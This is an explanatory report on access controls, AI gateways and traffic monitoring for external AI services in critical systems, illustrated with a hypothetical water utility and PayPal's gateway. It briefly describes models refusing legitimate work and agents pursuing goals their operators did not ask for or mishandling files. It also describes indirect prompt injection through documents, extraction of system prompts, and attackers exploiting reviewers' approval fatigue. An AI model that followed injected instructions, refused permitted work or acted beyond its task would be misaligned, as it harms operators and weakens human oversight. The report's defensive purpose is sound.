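# Access controls and traffic monitoring for external AI services in critical systems

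## How critical systems come to depend on external AI services

An external AI service is an AI model that one organisation, the provider, runs and other organisations use over a network, either directly or inside a product they have bought. Operators of critical systems such as power grids, water utilities, hospitals, banks and armed forces now send data to these services, use them for advice and sometimes let them carry out actions. Access controls and traffic monitoring limit the harm when something goes wrong. Access controls determine what the service may reach. Traffic monitoring records and inspects what passes between operator and provider, so that staff can notice trouble and end the connection if necessary.

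Many of these operators also run operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), contrasts a failed model at a bank, which may send someone a needless fraud alert, with a failed AI control system at a utility, which may leave homes without power or water. The comparison probably understates how badly a failure can harm a bank, but the physical consequences do set utilities apart.

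### One request, step by step

A hypothetical water utility supplies 300,000 people from two treatment works and about forty pumping stations. Its control room logs several thousand alarms a night, most of them trivial, and the utility pays an external AI provider to summarise them before the morning shift.

At six o'clock a program on the utility's office network collects the log and writes a request. The request contains the name of a model, a standing instruction to list the alarms that need a person's attention that day, and the log as plain text. The program sends the request to the provider's API, the interface that a customer's software uses to submit requests and receive answers.

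The request includes a credential, usually a long secret string called an API key. The provider uses it to identify the account, apply limits and send the bill. The key shows only that the caller has it, so anyone who copies it can make requests in the utility's name.

The program then opens an encrypted connection. It checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server, and the two machines agree on temporary keys. After that, the companies that carry the traffic can't read the data, but they can still see where it goes, when, and how much is sent.

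The server at the far end often belongs to an intermediary, such as a cloud company that resells the model, the vendor of a maintenance product that includes AI, or the utility's own AI gateway, which handles all its traffic to AI services. The intermediary decrypts each message, holds it in readable form, and sends it on over a new encrypted connection. A utility that bought the AI as a feature of another product may not know how many intermediaries its messages pass through.

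The provider's software decrypts the request and checks the API key. It may also screen the text for forbidden uses or add its own instructions before passing the request to the model. Because the model needs readable text, encryption in transit protects the utility from outsiders on the network but not from the provider.

The answer returns by the same route, and for the alarm summary the exchange ends there. But the utility's program can also tell the model which tools are available, such as a search of the maintenance database. The answer may then contain a tool call, which is a structured request for the utility's software to do something. The model produces only the text of the request. The utility's software decides whether to run the query, runs it with a separate credential for the utility's own systems, and sends the result to the provider in a new request. A model that works on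 a task over many such rounds is called an agent, and each round sends more of the operator's data to the provider. In some arrangements, the operator gives the provider a credential, and the provider's servers call the operator's systems directly, without going through the operator's software.

| Point in the exchange | Who can read the message | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's software | Staff and programs with access to that machine | The same people and programs, and anyone who can write into the data it collects |
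| Network | Nobody, while the encryption holds | Nobody unnoticed, though carriers can delay or block it |
| Intermediary | The intermediary, and anyone who has broken into it | The same, including by sending the request to a different model |
| Provider | The provider's systems and its authorised staff | The provider, which also controls the model's version and settings |
| Tool call, back at the operator | The operator's software and the system it queries | The operator's software, which can also refuse the call |

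Attackers who can only write into the data are easy to overlook. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an attacker who has no access to the model but controls a document, email or web page that it will later read. If that text contains instructions, the model may follow them, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. At the water utility, a contractor's fault report could carry such instructions into the request without anyone stealing a key or breaking encryption. Natanzi and Tang also advise against putting secrets in a model's standing instructions, because users have ways to extract those instructions.

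### Reading, advising, acting

How much this matters depends on what the service can do with what it receives. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same malicious sentence can be harmless to an isolated chatbot and dangerous to an agent that can write to a database. Access can be divided into three levels, and the water utility has one use of an AI service at each.

At the lowest level, the service reads the utility's alarm log and returns a summary. The log describes the utility's equipment and its weak spots, so sending it to the service risks disclosing them. The summary may also leave out an alarm, which then may get no attention until the afternoon.

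At the next level, the service advises. It reads inspection notes and drafts maintenance orders, and a planner approves, edits or rejects each one. A bad draft can lead staff to take the wrong pump out of service, but only if the planner approves it.

At the highest level of dependence, the service controls equipment directly. Every fifteen minutes it receives reservoir levels, forecast demand and electricity prices, and it returns a tool call that sets pump speeds, with the aim of pumping when power is cheap. A mistake can empty a reservoir or burst a main, and no person checks the tool call before the pumps respond.

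An AI service that is meant only to advise can end up issuing maintenance orders in practice. A planner with two hundred draft orders to review before lunch, nearly all of them sound, will start approving them at a glance.

### How a provider can behave strangely

An operator may need to restrict or remove a service for quite different reasons:

- An outage: the service stops answering because of a fault, an overload or the provider's financial collapse.
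- A silent change: the provider alters the model or its settings without telling the customer, and familiar questions start to get different answers.
- Refusal of requests: the model, or a filter in front of it, declines legitimate work, perhaps because an alarm about chlorine dosing resembles a question about poison.
- Stolen credentials or a compromised intermediary: an outsider makes requests with the utility's key, or reads and rewrites its traffic from inside a company in the middle.
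- A model pursuing something other than its task: an agent takes steps that the operator did not ask for and would not want.
- Withdrawal: the provider or a government decides to end or suspend the service, as in the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Only credential theft and the compromise of an intermediary are malicious by definition, and a third party is normally responsible. Outages and silent changes mostly come from ordinary engineering, though an attacker can cause an outage by flooding the service with traffic. Refusals come from caution. Withdrawal is deliberate but may be lawful, and sometimes the customer's own side orders it, as when the Pentagon removed Anthropic's model Claude.

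A model that departs from its task is the hardest case to classify, because an attacker may have planted instructions in the text it reads, or its training may have gone wrong without anyone intending harm. Official risk assessments now include this possibility. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, refers to recent incidents that illustrate how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups.

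These causes can look alike from the control room. If the pump-speed service returns an odd setting, the cause may be an unannounced change, a tampered message, a misbehaving model or a faulty level sensor. The duty engineer has to deal with the pumps before finding out which.

### How widely critical sectors use AI

Finance has the best figures. The Bank of England conducted a survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, and published it as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them use AI. The figure was 75% in the 2024 edition, up from 58% in 2022, although the regulators warn that changes in respondents and scope limit the comparison.

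Adoption figures also depend on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 that found only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The surveys' different dates and the inclusion of estate agents explain part of the gap, but firm size probably explains much of it, since larger firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. Large firms are also the ones whose failure would spread to others, so the higher figure is the better guide for critical systems.

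Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that third parties supplied 39% of all the AI systems surveyed, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, the third-party share was 53%, up from 35% two years earlier. These shares are only a rough measure of the use of external AI services, because a bought product can run on the firm's own machines and a system the firm built itself can call an outside model.

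The 53% applies only to high-materiality systems. Firms put about 7% of their AI systems in that class in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, though the absolute number rose. Systems that were both third-party and highly material therefore made up a little under 4% of the total in 2026, compared with between 5% and 6% in 2024. AI has spread fastest into less material uses, but outside suppliers now provide most of the highly material systems.

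Firms don't know these suppliers' systems well. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party AI, compared with 77% for systems they had developed internally, and that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. According to DIGIT, only around half of the firms that completed the full survey said they did ongoing monitoring.

Few banks have yet given AI agents the higher levels of access. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% use agents for decision support, 46% let them execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% let them act with human approval for certain steps. Only 2% have agents with broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expect agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

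The evidence for electricity companies is thinner but shows a similar pattern. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast energy demand and 53% use it for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring. Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned American utilities in April 2026. According to T&D World, the survey found that the utilities were moving from pilot projects into operations, with inspections and early fault detection among the most mature uses. Real-time autonomous control of the grid remains limited for security, regulatory and operational reasons, according to Verdantix's *Market Insight* on grid operations. None of these figures separates external services from models that a utility runs itself.

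Water utilities are further behind in adopting AI. In 2023, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* found that 12 of 49 large American utilities had used AI in some form, mostly as experiments or partial models. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 professionals, found that just 2% of utilities were using it at scale. In an industry survey by the American Water Works Association (AWWA), 56% of respondents expected some benefit from generative AI, but 49% had no policy governing AI use. The invented utility's pump controller is still plausible. *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI*, a blog post by Xylem, which sells water technology, describes a sanitation district in Virginia that has piloted generative AI to optimise power consumption and chemical dosing across its operations.

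About half of National Health Service trusts in England can use AI to help read chest X-rays, according to Wee's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Internet Policy Review, 2026).

### Usefulness and removal

The more useful an external service is, the more access it tends to have, and the harder it is to remove. The water utility could drop its alarm summaries tomorrow, and staff would only have some tedious reading to do. The pump controller is harder to remove because it is useful only if it sees live reservoir levels and can change speeds without waiting for a person. After two years, the budget is based on cheaper electricity, the engineers who used to set the schedule by hand have retired or lost practice, and other software depends on the service's output. Each safeguard also reduces the benefit. The controller plans badly without live readings, and requiring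 human approval means having someone available every fifteen minutes, day and night.

Pendleton and colleagues see this dependence developing across American infrastructure. They argue that as AI displaces labour, reliance grows and people have fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or to reverse course, and they want remedies in place before reversal becomes prohibitively expensive. As a precedent, they cite the utilities that began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also note that the dependence is mutual, because AI data centres need power, water and telecommunications. A long regional power cut could therefore disable the AI service that a utility was counting on to recover.

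The failure of UKCloud, a British cloud provider that served public bodies, gives some idea of what leaving a provider involves. A court ordered its liquidation in October 2022. Wee says the government put in £20 million of working capital to keep the services running, and that customers had moved elsewhere by February 2023, reportedly without unexpected disruption. An orderly exit was possible, but it took about four months and public money, even for ordinary cloud hosting. With a proprietary AI service, Wee adds, exporting the data may not preserve what the model did, and a replacement may need testing and validation before it can take over.

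In the Bank and FCA survey, 40% of responding financial firms rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

There are four main views on what operators and governments should do about this dependence. The first is that operators should keep external AI out of the control path, the chain of systems that turns a decision into a physical or otherwise binding action, so that losing the service never stops the critical system. The second is that operators can allow the connection but should route all of it through a gateway and give the service only the permissions each task requires. The third is that operators should run the model on machines that the provider can neither reach nor switch off. The fourth is that public authorities should supervise the providers directly, because an individual customer such as a water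 utility cannot inspect a large AI company or bargain with it on equal terms.

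## The case for keeping external AI out of the control path

On this view, an external AI service may read an operator's data and advise its staff, but only the staff and the operator's own equipment may act on the physical system. The main advantage is that staff can deal with a fault before diagnosing it. If the service fails, changes without notice or starts giving odd answers, a water utility's engineers can disconnect it on suspicion alone without stopping the pumps. The main remaining danger is that someone acts on bad advice.

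### Official advice

The fullest official statement is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Its four principles are voluntary.

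The first principle is to understand AI and its particular risks. The agencies warn that AI may be too unreliable to make critical industrial decisions by itself and can fabricate plausible but false data. They conclude that large language models (LLMs), the models that read and write text, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. By safety they mean protection from physical harm. Whether this covers the pump-speed service is arguable, because the service chooses settings to save electricity, but a bad choice can still burst a main.

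The agencies don't object to all AI near machinery. They note that some modern controllers already run small predictive models, trained in advance, to spot anomalies or balance loads. LLMs, by contrast, are typically used in business networks, on data exported from OT. A small model inside a controller keeps working when an outside company has an outage.

Under the second principle, operators first ask whether an established technique would do the job without AI. If they still choose AI, they must decide what data may leave their systems. CISA and its partners advise against giving sensitive data to externally hosted models. They want extra protection for engineering data such as network diagrams, asset inventories and control logic, which stays valuable to attackers. They also want to protect short-lived measurements such as pressure and flow, which reveal patterns of activity and may persist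 inside a model trained on them. They add that a foreign provider may have to follow orders from its own government.

For access in the other direction, the agencies recommend that operators push data out of the OT network, so that the AI system never has standing access into it. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, partly because AI may respond too slowly for the process. Some vendors now sell OT devices with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and the agencies list what operators should seek from them:

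- a contract that describes the product's AI features in detail
- a software bill of materials, which lists the product's components, and information about where its models run
- a warning whenever the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a policy on where operational data goes, how the vendor stores it and whether the vendor may train on it
- a way to run the product on site, or without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud
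- a means for the operator to switch AI features off

Under the third principle, which covers governance and testing, operators should try the system on test equipment before using it in production, log traffic to AI services, and track which machine and which user or program sent data out. They should also set in advance the performance thresholds below which the plant goes back to running without AI.

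The fourth principle covers oversight and fail-safe behaviour. CISA and its partners hold people responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use. If the AI only makes recommendations, staff can review them through the existing change-approval procedure. The agencies urge caution with systems that influence control directly, because trouble can escalate before anyone notices. They suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to prompt a person to intervene. When the AI fails, the process should revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

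The December guidance discourages AI control but does not forbid it. In January 2026, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partners including CISA published a firmer rule in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. Under that rule, monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over OT equipment. However, the NCSC presents its principles as goals, not minimum requirements.

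Official advice on AI agents is also strict. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD and five partner agencies, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. The guide's audience includes critical infrastructure operators, but it covers agents in IT environments and refers readers to the December guidance for governing AI in OT. In August, after an incident involving an agent, ASD (2026) repeated the low-risk rule and recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

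### Zones, copies and one-way links

The water utility could follow this advice by dividing its network into three zones. The inner zone holds the pump controllers and the control room. The outer zone is the office network, which connects to the internet. A buffer called a demilitarised zone (DMZ) sits between them.

The historian, a database in the inner zone, records readings from the pumps and reservoirs. NCSC recommends copying its data, one way only, to a second historian in the DMZ. Office programs query the copy, and the external AI service gets only what those programs send. An attacker who takes over the alarm-summary program can read the copy but has no route to a pump.

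"Outward-only" can mean that connections may start only from inside the network, or that data may flow only outward. Firewalls often enforce the first rule, which still lets data flow both ways once a connection is open. A pump controller could call an AI provider's API, receive a new pump speed in the reply and apply it, without any inbound connection. To keep the AI out of the control path, the operator has to block the reply as well.

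A data diode enforces one-way flow in hardware. It is typically a fibre-optic link with a light source on the OT side and only a detector on the other, so no faulty setting can reverse it. The sender never gets confirmation that data arrived, so the system must repeat messages or tolerate gaps, and remote repairs need another route in. The NCSC points out that a diode enforces only the direction of flow. Confidential data can leave through it as easily as harmless data. The NCSC also warns against installing a second diode in the opposite direction to get an API working again and relying on software on the trusted side to handle whatever comes in.

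CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published on 29 April with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, warns about relying on such barriers. It does not discuss AI, but its approach applies to any outside connection. Zero trust means that no user, device or program gets access just because it is inside the network, and that operators plan as though an attacker has already broken in. The agencies note that air gaps (complete physical separation between networks) can fail and create a false sense of isolation. They therefore recommend finer controls within each zone, down to separate read and write permissions for individual values in a controller. With these permissions, the water utility's data-export program could read a reservoir level but could not change a pump speed, even if an attacker had taken over the program.

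Under the April guide, each zone should rely as little as possible on outside networks, and the response plan should state when and where to disconnect and who has authority to do it. CISA and its co-authors caution that isolation can itself disrupt a process or cause an accident, so security staff and operators need to work out what can continue during isolation, and for how long. NCSC notes that a site with a diode may be able to keep sending readings out through it while cutting its other connections.

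### Safety limits that no AI output can override

Because network separation can fail, the operator also needs limits that work without it. CISA recommends keeping safety systems separate from control systems, so that an attacker who compromises the controls cannot also disable the protection. At a pumping station, a pressure switch can cut the pump's power when pressure in the main gets too high, and a float switch can stop the pump before its source tank runs dry. Neither switch takes instructions over the network, so an AI service or an intruder with a stolen password cannot change these limits.

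Suppose a reservoir holds one day's supply, and a local controller starts refilling it whenever it falls to 40%. When refilling starts, staff still have more than nine hours of water at average demand, however bad the AI's schedule is. But such limits rule out only the worst outcomes. A faulty service could keep every reservoir just above 40% just before a heatwave without triggering the controllers. And because each limit applies to only one station, all forty stations could stay within their limits and still overload the local power supply by starting their pumps at the same moment.

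### The water utility's three uses

The alarm summaries and the draft maintenance orders survive under this view. The pump-speed service survives only as advice.

| Use | What the service sees | What happens to its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm summary | Alarm texts and times from the DMZ copy, with codes in place of site names | Staff read it beside the full alarm list |
| Maintenance orders | Inspection notes and equipment numbers, without network diagrams or control logic | A planner approves, edits or rejects each draft in the office system |
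| Pump speeds | Past reservoir levels, demand forecasts and electricity prices | An engineer reviews a daily plan, and the utility's own controllers carry it out |

The alarm summary needs the least change. Fixed rules should pick out the alarms that need an immediate response, because the model's summary might leave one out. For maintenance orders, the service's credential should let it create drafts but not release them.

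The pump-speed service loses the most. It now sends settings 96 times a day, and an engineer who spent two minutes reviewing each would need more than three hours a day. An engineer could practically review one daily plan instead, but the service could then no longer respond when demand jumps at noon. The utility might argue for keeping automatic control under the December guidance, with thresholds that call in an engineer, but it probably could not do so under the NCSC's rule.

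### Approval by habit

A person between the advice and the action helps only if that person checks the advice. The evidence on this is discouraging.

The clearest figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

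Those numbers don't apply directly to a maintenance planner. The researchers simulated the AI, and its 30% error rate in the main part of the test is far higher than a utility would tolerate. Rarer errors could be even harder to catch, though, because a reviewer who hasn't seen one for weeks has less reason to look for errors.

Pilots showed a similar tendency in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), an experiment on choosing an airport for a diversion. In one scenario the AI recommended Hanover, which the company preferred but which was running out of capacity. Six of the eight pilots who received a direct recommendation chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight without AI. With two other designs of AI support, four and three of eight pilots did so. The groups were too small for a precise estimate, but the results suggest that the way software presents its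 advice may matter.

The December guidance recommends explainable AI so that staff can understand and check its output, but this may not help much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce deference to AI and can even increase trust in wrong advice. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check. The review does give a reason to keep AI advice. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, although incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

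With AI agents, the number of approvals is itself a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval gave them too little information to judge it. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. A utility whose planner accepts 99% of drafts therefore can't tell from that figure whether the drafts are good.

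Attackers may also exploit approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both described it as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. Researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks that wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Supporters of separation can reply that operators should ask for fewer approvals and make each one meaningful. Microsoft told the same consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. ASD and its partners add that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating staff between tasks, sharing oversight across shifts, giving people regular practice without AI, and tracking how acceptance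 rates change with fatigue. These ideas are plausible because over-reliance on automation appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but that does not show that they would work in a control room.

A planner's approval need not be the last barrier against a bad order. The utility's maintenance software can refuse any order that would leave a station without a working pump, whoever approved it. If four of 200 drafts are bad and the planner catches two, the software can still block the other two if they would shut a station down. Separation protects the utility well when fixed rules and physical limits back it up, but poorly when it depends on a planner's signature.

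### AI inside vendor products

External AI can enter a utility's control path even if the utility bans it. A replacement controller may arrive with an AI feature that connects to the manufacturer's cloud, or a software update may add one to equipment the utility bought years ago. External AI can also enter through remote maintenance. When a vendor's technician logs in with a valid account, the utility cannot easily tell whether the technician or an AI agent is choosing the commands.

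Utilities need technical controls as well as the contract terms in the December guidance. NCSC recommends that vendors connect to an intermediary machine in the DMZ, which relays the session so that no outsider reaches the equipment directly. CISA suggests opening that access only for agreed maintenance periods and recording each session. The firewall can block and log every outbound connection the utility hasn't approved, including an undeclared AI feature's attempts to reach its cloud. Inspection tools that parse industrial protocols can let a vendor read values while blocking commands that change them.

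These measures work only on routes that the utility knows about. NCSC warns of radio links that do not appear on network diagrams and of undocumented devices inside supplied products. A controller with its own mobile-data connection would bypass the firewall. Contract terms also depend on bargaining power, and a utility with 300,000 customers may not have enough to make a large manufacturer provide an off switch. CISA also observes that the shift to the cloud has made it harder to buy security software that runs entirely on the operator's premises.

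### What separation costs

Separation gives up some of the AI's benefit. With a daily plan, the water utility loses part of the savings from the pump-speed service. The loss is probably modest if the utility knows its electricity prices a day ahead, but it could be large if prices change unpredictably during the day. Diodes, duplicate databases and staff time for reviews also cost money.

Supporters reply that a remote service is a poor choice for fast control. CISA and its partners note that AI may not meet OT's strict timing requirements, and a connection to a distant data centre adds delay. Conventional automation or a small predictive model on site can respond quickly without an outside provider. Separation also gives engineers more reason to keep practising manual control. In their advice on AI agents, ASD and its partners tell organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead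 of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

Better models will weaken the argument from unreliability, but a provider could still go bankrupt or a government could order it to suspend the service, so the case for being able to run critical systems without external AI remains.

Keeping external AI out of the control path is harder outside operational technology (OT). A bank's fraud check has to approve or block a card payment while the customer waits, so employees can't review each one first. The bank can cap the size of a payment or fall back on simpler rules, but a decision to block a payment still takes effect directly. If the bank wants an external model to make that decision, it has to allow the model's answers into the control path and limit their effects.

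## The case for connecting through a gateway with narrow permissions

A bank that lets an external model block card payments has put that model in its control path. Supporters of gateways accept this for banks and utilities if every call to the service passes through a single AI gateway and the service can do little beyond its task. The gateway enforces rules on the traffic and keeps records of it. Permissions follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a person, program or service only the access its task requires. For example, a model that drafts maintenance orders would have access to inspection notes but not customer records.

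Without a gateway, each application commonly holds its own key and calls a provider directly. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe the gateway they built at the payments company PayPal to avoid this. They argue that direct connections work for one team and one model but not for thousands of engineers, because long-lived keys spread through applications and cannot be revoked centrally, and each team logs traffic and protects data in its own way.

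Central control also makes a provider easier to remove. If thirty programs each hold a key, staff have to find all thirty to cut off the provider, whereas with a gateway they can block one route.

However, a gateway covers only the traffic that goes through it. An AI feature inside a purchased product may bypass it by calling the vendor's cloud with the vendor's own key, and the operator usually can't filter the contents of that traffic. The gap could be large, since outside suppliers provide most of the highly material AI at UK financial firms.

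### A request through PayPal's gateway

Suppose a program at PayPal uses a model to summarise a customer's complaint. The program presents an internal credential that identifies it to the gateway. Developers have personal tokens tied to their corporate identity, and business applications have credentials tied to their registration, but neither developers nor applications hold a provider's key.

The gateway then reads which model the program has requested and checks whether the caller may use it. A business unit can switch a model off for its own staff, but it can't switch on a model that central administrators have locked. For employees, the rules name senior leaders and apply to everyone who reports to them, so a team that changes departments comes under the new department's rules without anyone editing a list. A request for a forbidden model gets the same "not found" reply as a request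 for a model that doesn't exist, which stops callers from discovering restricted models by guessing.

If the task involves sensitive data, a filter inspects the text before it leaves PayPal. The filter combines fixed patterns with a detection model that PayPal runs itself, because whether a number is sensitive can depend on its context. Depending on the task's policy, the gateway blocks the request, masks the sensitive parts, or replaces them with realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the answer. Masking can remove information the task needs. For example, a model can't apply an age limit if the date of birth is masked. A substitute date keeps the format but could change whether the customer meets the limit. The filter also misses some sensitive data, and Sasidharan and colleagues say only that it reduces exposure.

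Next, the gateway obtains a credential that the provider accepts and attaches it to the request. For business applications, the credential is short-lived and covers only the calling application. The application never receives it, so someone who steals the application's settings doesn't get a provider's key.

The gateway also tracks each person's spending on each model and compares it with daily, weekly and monthly budgets. It can send a warning as someone approaches a limit and pause or block further requests at the limit. A block covers only the models in that budget, so a developer who has used up the allowance for an expensive model can continue with a cheaper one. These budgets apply to people, including those who act through other platforms. PayPal handles application traffic separately, through each application's registration. A water utility's requests come mostly from programs running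 on timers, so it would need budgets for those programs.

Each provider has its own message format, so the gateway translates both the request and the answer. An application can then switch to another provider's model without new code, although the new model may not do the job as well.

Finally, the gateway records the caller, the model, the amount of text processed and the cost. An earlier version held these records in a queue in memory and lost some without warning when the queue filled or the program shut down. The proxy that carries the traffic now writes them to its own log, even when a connection breaks halfway or the gateway rejects the request. Staff can search the records for unusual activity.

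None of these steps controls what an agent does with the operator's own systems. PayPal uses a separate system to decide which tools an AI program may reach, and Sasidharan and colleagues are still working on routing tool calls through the same entry point as model calls. An operator that installs only a model gateway may know who called a model and what the call cost, but have no control over the database queries that the model's output triggers.

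### When part of the gateway fails

The designers of a gateway have to decide whether a check that breaks should block requests (fail closed) or let them through (fail open).

| What breaks | What PayPal's gateway does |
|---|---|
| The service that checks identity and permissions | Rejects the request |
| An access rule | Denies access |
| A spending rule | Denies the request if the rule is in force, or logs the error if the rule is on trial |
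| The sensitive-data filter | Doesn't send the request |
| An update to the rules | Keeps the last working version |
| The rules at start-up | Refuses to start |
| The service that collects performance figures | Lets the traffic continue |

The reasoning is that an access rule is useless if an outage can switch it off, but a fault in the measuring equipment shouldn't stop the business. PayPal also runs new rules in "shadow mode" first, where the gateway works out what each rule would have blocked without blocking anything. That way, a badly written rule can't cut off the whole company on the day it's introduced.

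Failing closed is simple when it only makes a developer wait for an answer. A water utility's pumps still need instructions when the gateway blocks messages, so the utility can fail closed safely only if its local controllers can take over with a stored schedule. The utility may also want stricter rules for records than for performance figures. An alarm summary can go ahead without a log entry, but a command that changes a pump speed probably shouldn't, because engineers investigating a burst main will need to know who or what sent it.

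### Scale and delay

By September 2026, more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business applications used PayPal's gateway. It gave access to more than 100 models, handled about 200 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day, and supported over 2,000 simultaneous voice calls.

In a benchmark by Sasidharan and colleagues, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds to each request, and 11 milliseconds or less to 99% of them. Two small servers handled more than 2,200 requests a second without a failure. The test used a simulated provider that always took 110 milliseconds to answer, and it measured the added delay only on outgoing requests. All the simulated users shared one credential, so the gateway could check it from memory. The benchmark covered only the core path, and Sasidharan and colleagues warn that the delay in production varies with the policies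 and features in use. A utility that filters every request should expect more than 4 milliseconds, but even a full second would make no difference to its pump-speed service, which sends one request every fifteen minutes.

Reliability matters more, because a broken gateway cuts off every AI service, even when the providers are working. PayPal reports 99.999% availability by its own measure, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. It achieves this with sites in several regions and about 52,000 lines of its own code, not counting tests. A utility with 300,000 customers won't build anything similar, so it will buy a gateway or install an open-source one and depend on whoever maintains it.

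### Permissions for the water utility

The utility would start with an allowlist, so that the gateway forwards requests only to named providers and models. The firewall has to block every other machine from reaching AI providers' addresses, or a program with its own API key could bypass the gateway.

Each program gets its own short-lived credential. A thief who copies the alarm program's credential can request alarm summaries until it expires, but can't use it to reach the maintenance database or the pumps. If all the programs shared one credential, the same theft would expose every system they can reach, and the records wouldn't show which program it was stolen from.

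Every tool should have separate read and write permissions, and the safest place to enforce them is in the system the tool uses. If the account that searches the maintenance database has no permission to change it, no tool call through that account can change it, even when the gateway's rules are wrong. Instructing the model not to change the database is no substitute, since an indirect prompt injection may override the instruction.

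Limits on rate and value cap how often the service can act and how much each action can change. The gateway also removes whatever the task doesn't need before it sends anything. For the utility's three uses, the permissions might look like this:

| Permission | Alarm summaries | Maintenance orders | Pump speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | One named model | One named model | One named model, which engineers have tested for this task |
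| Credential | Lasts ten minutes | Lasts one hour | Lasts five minutes, with a new one for each plan |
| Data sent | Alarm texts and times, with codes for site names | Inspection notes and equipment numbers, without staff names | Reservoir levels, expected demand and electricity prices, with codes for stations |
| Read access | None beyond the log in the request | Maintenance history | None beyond the readings in the request |
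| Write access | None | Create drafts, but not release them | Set the speed of listed pumps within a fixed range |
| Limits | Three requests a day | 250 drafts a day | One plan every 15 minutes, a change of at most 10% of full speed per pump, and no more than four pump starts at once |
| If a check fails | Staff read the full alarm list | Planners write the orders | Local controllers follow a stored schedule |

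The figures are invented, and the utility's engineers would have to work out the real ones. This approach differs most from keeping AI out of the control path in the pump column, because there the service acts without waiting for an engineer. A checkpoint that receives the whole plan can also limit how many pumps start at once, which the safety switches at individual stations can't do.

Limits on single actions are not enough. If a pump's speed may change by 10% of full speed every fifteen minutes, ten plans can take it from full speed to a stop in about two and a half hours. The utility also needs a limit on the total effect, such as rejecting any plan that would take a reservoir below half full before morning. These limits can also block a correct plan. If firefighters suddenly draw a lot of water, the right response may be a bigger change than the service is allowed to make, and the local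 controllers or an engineer will have to make it.

The same approach suits the bank better than separation does. The bank can let the model block individual card payments but cap how many it blocks in an hour. Once the model reaches the cap, simpler rules take over and staff investigate. Some customers will still have valid payments refused, but a faulty model can't stop every card at once.

Permissions tend to grow over time because staff complain when the gateway blocks something they need, but nobody notices a permission that no program uses. To counter this in its spending rules, PayPal makes temporary increases expire automatically and prevents administrators from approving their own requests to change a business unit's limits. A utility could apply both practices to write access, since an old write permission can do more damage than an old budget.

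### What providers keep

The provider may keep data that the gateway sends out for some time. Many business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their requests and answers, but Anthropic has moved away from this for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for every version of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even when customers use them through another company's cloud. Automated systems check the stored text for misuse. Anthropic deletes the text after the retention period unless it has opened a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep the text.

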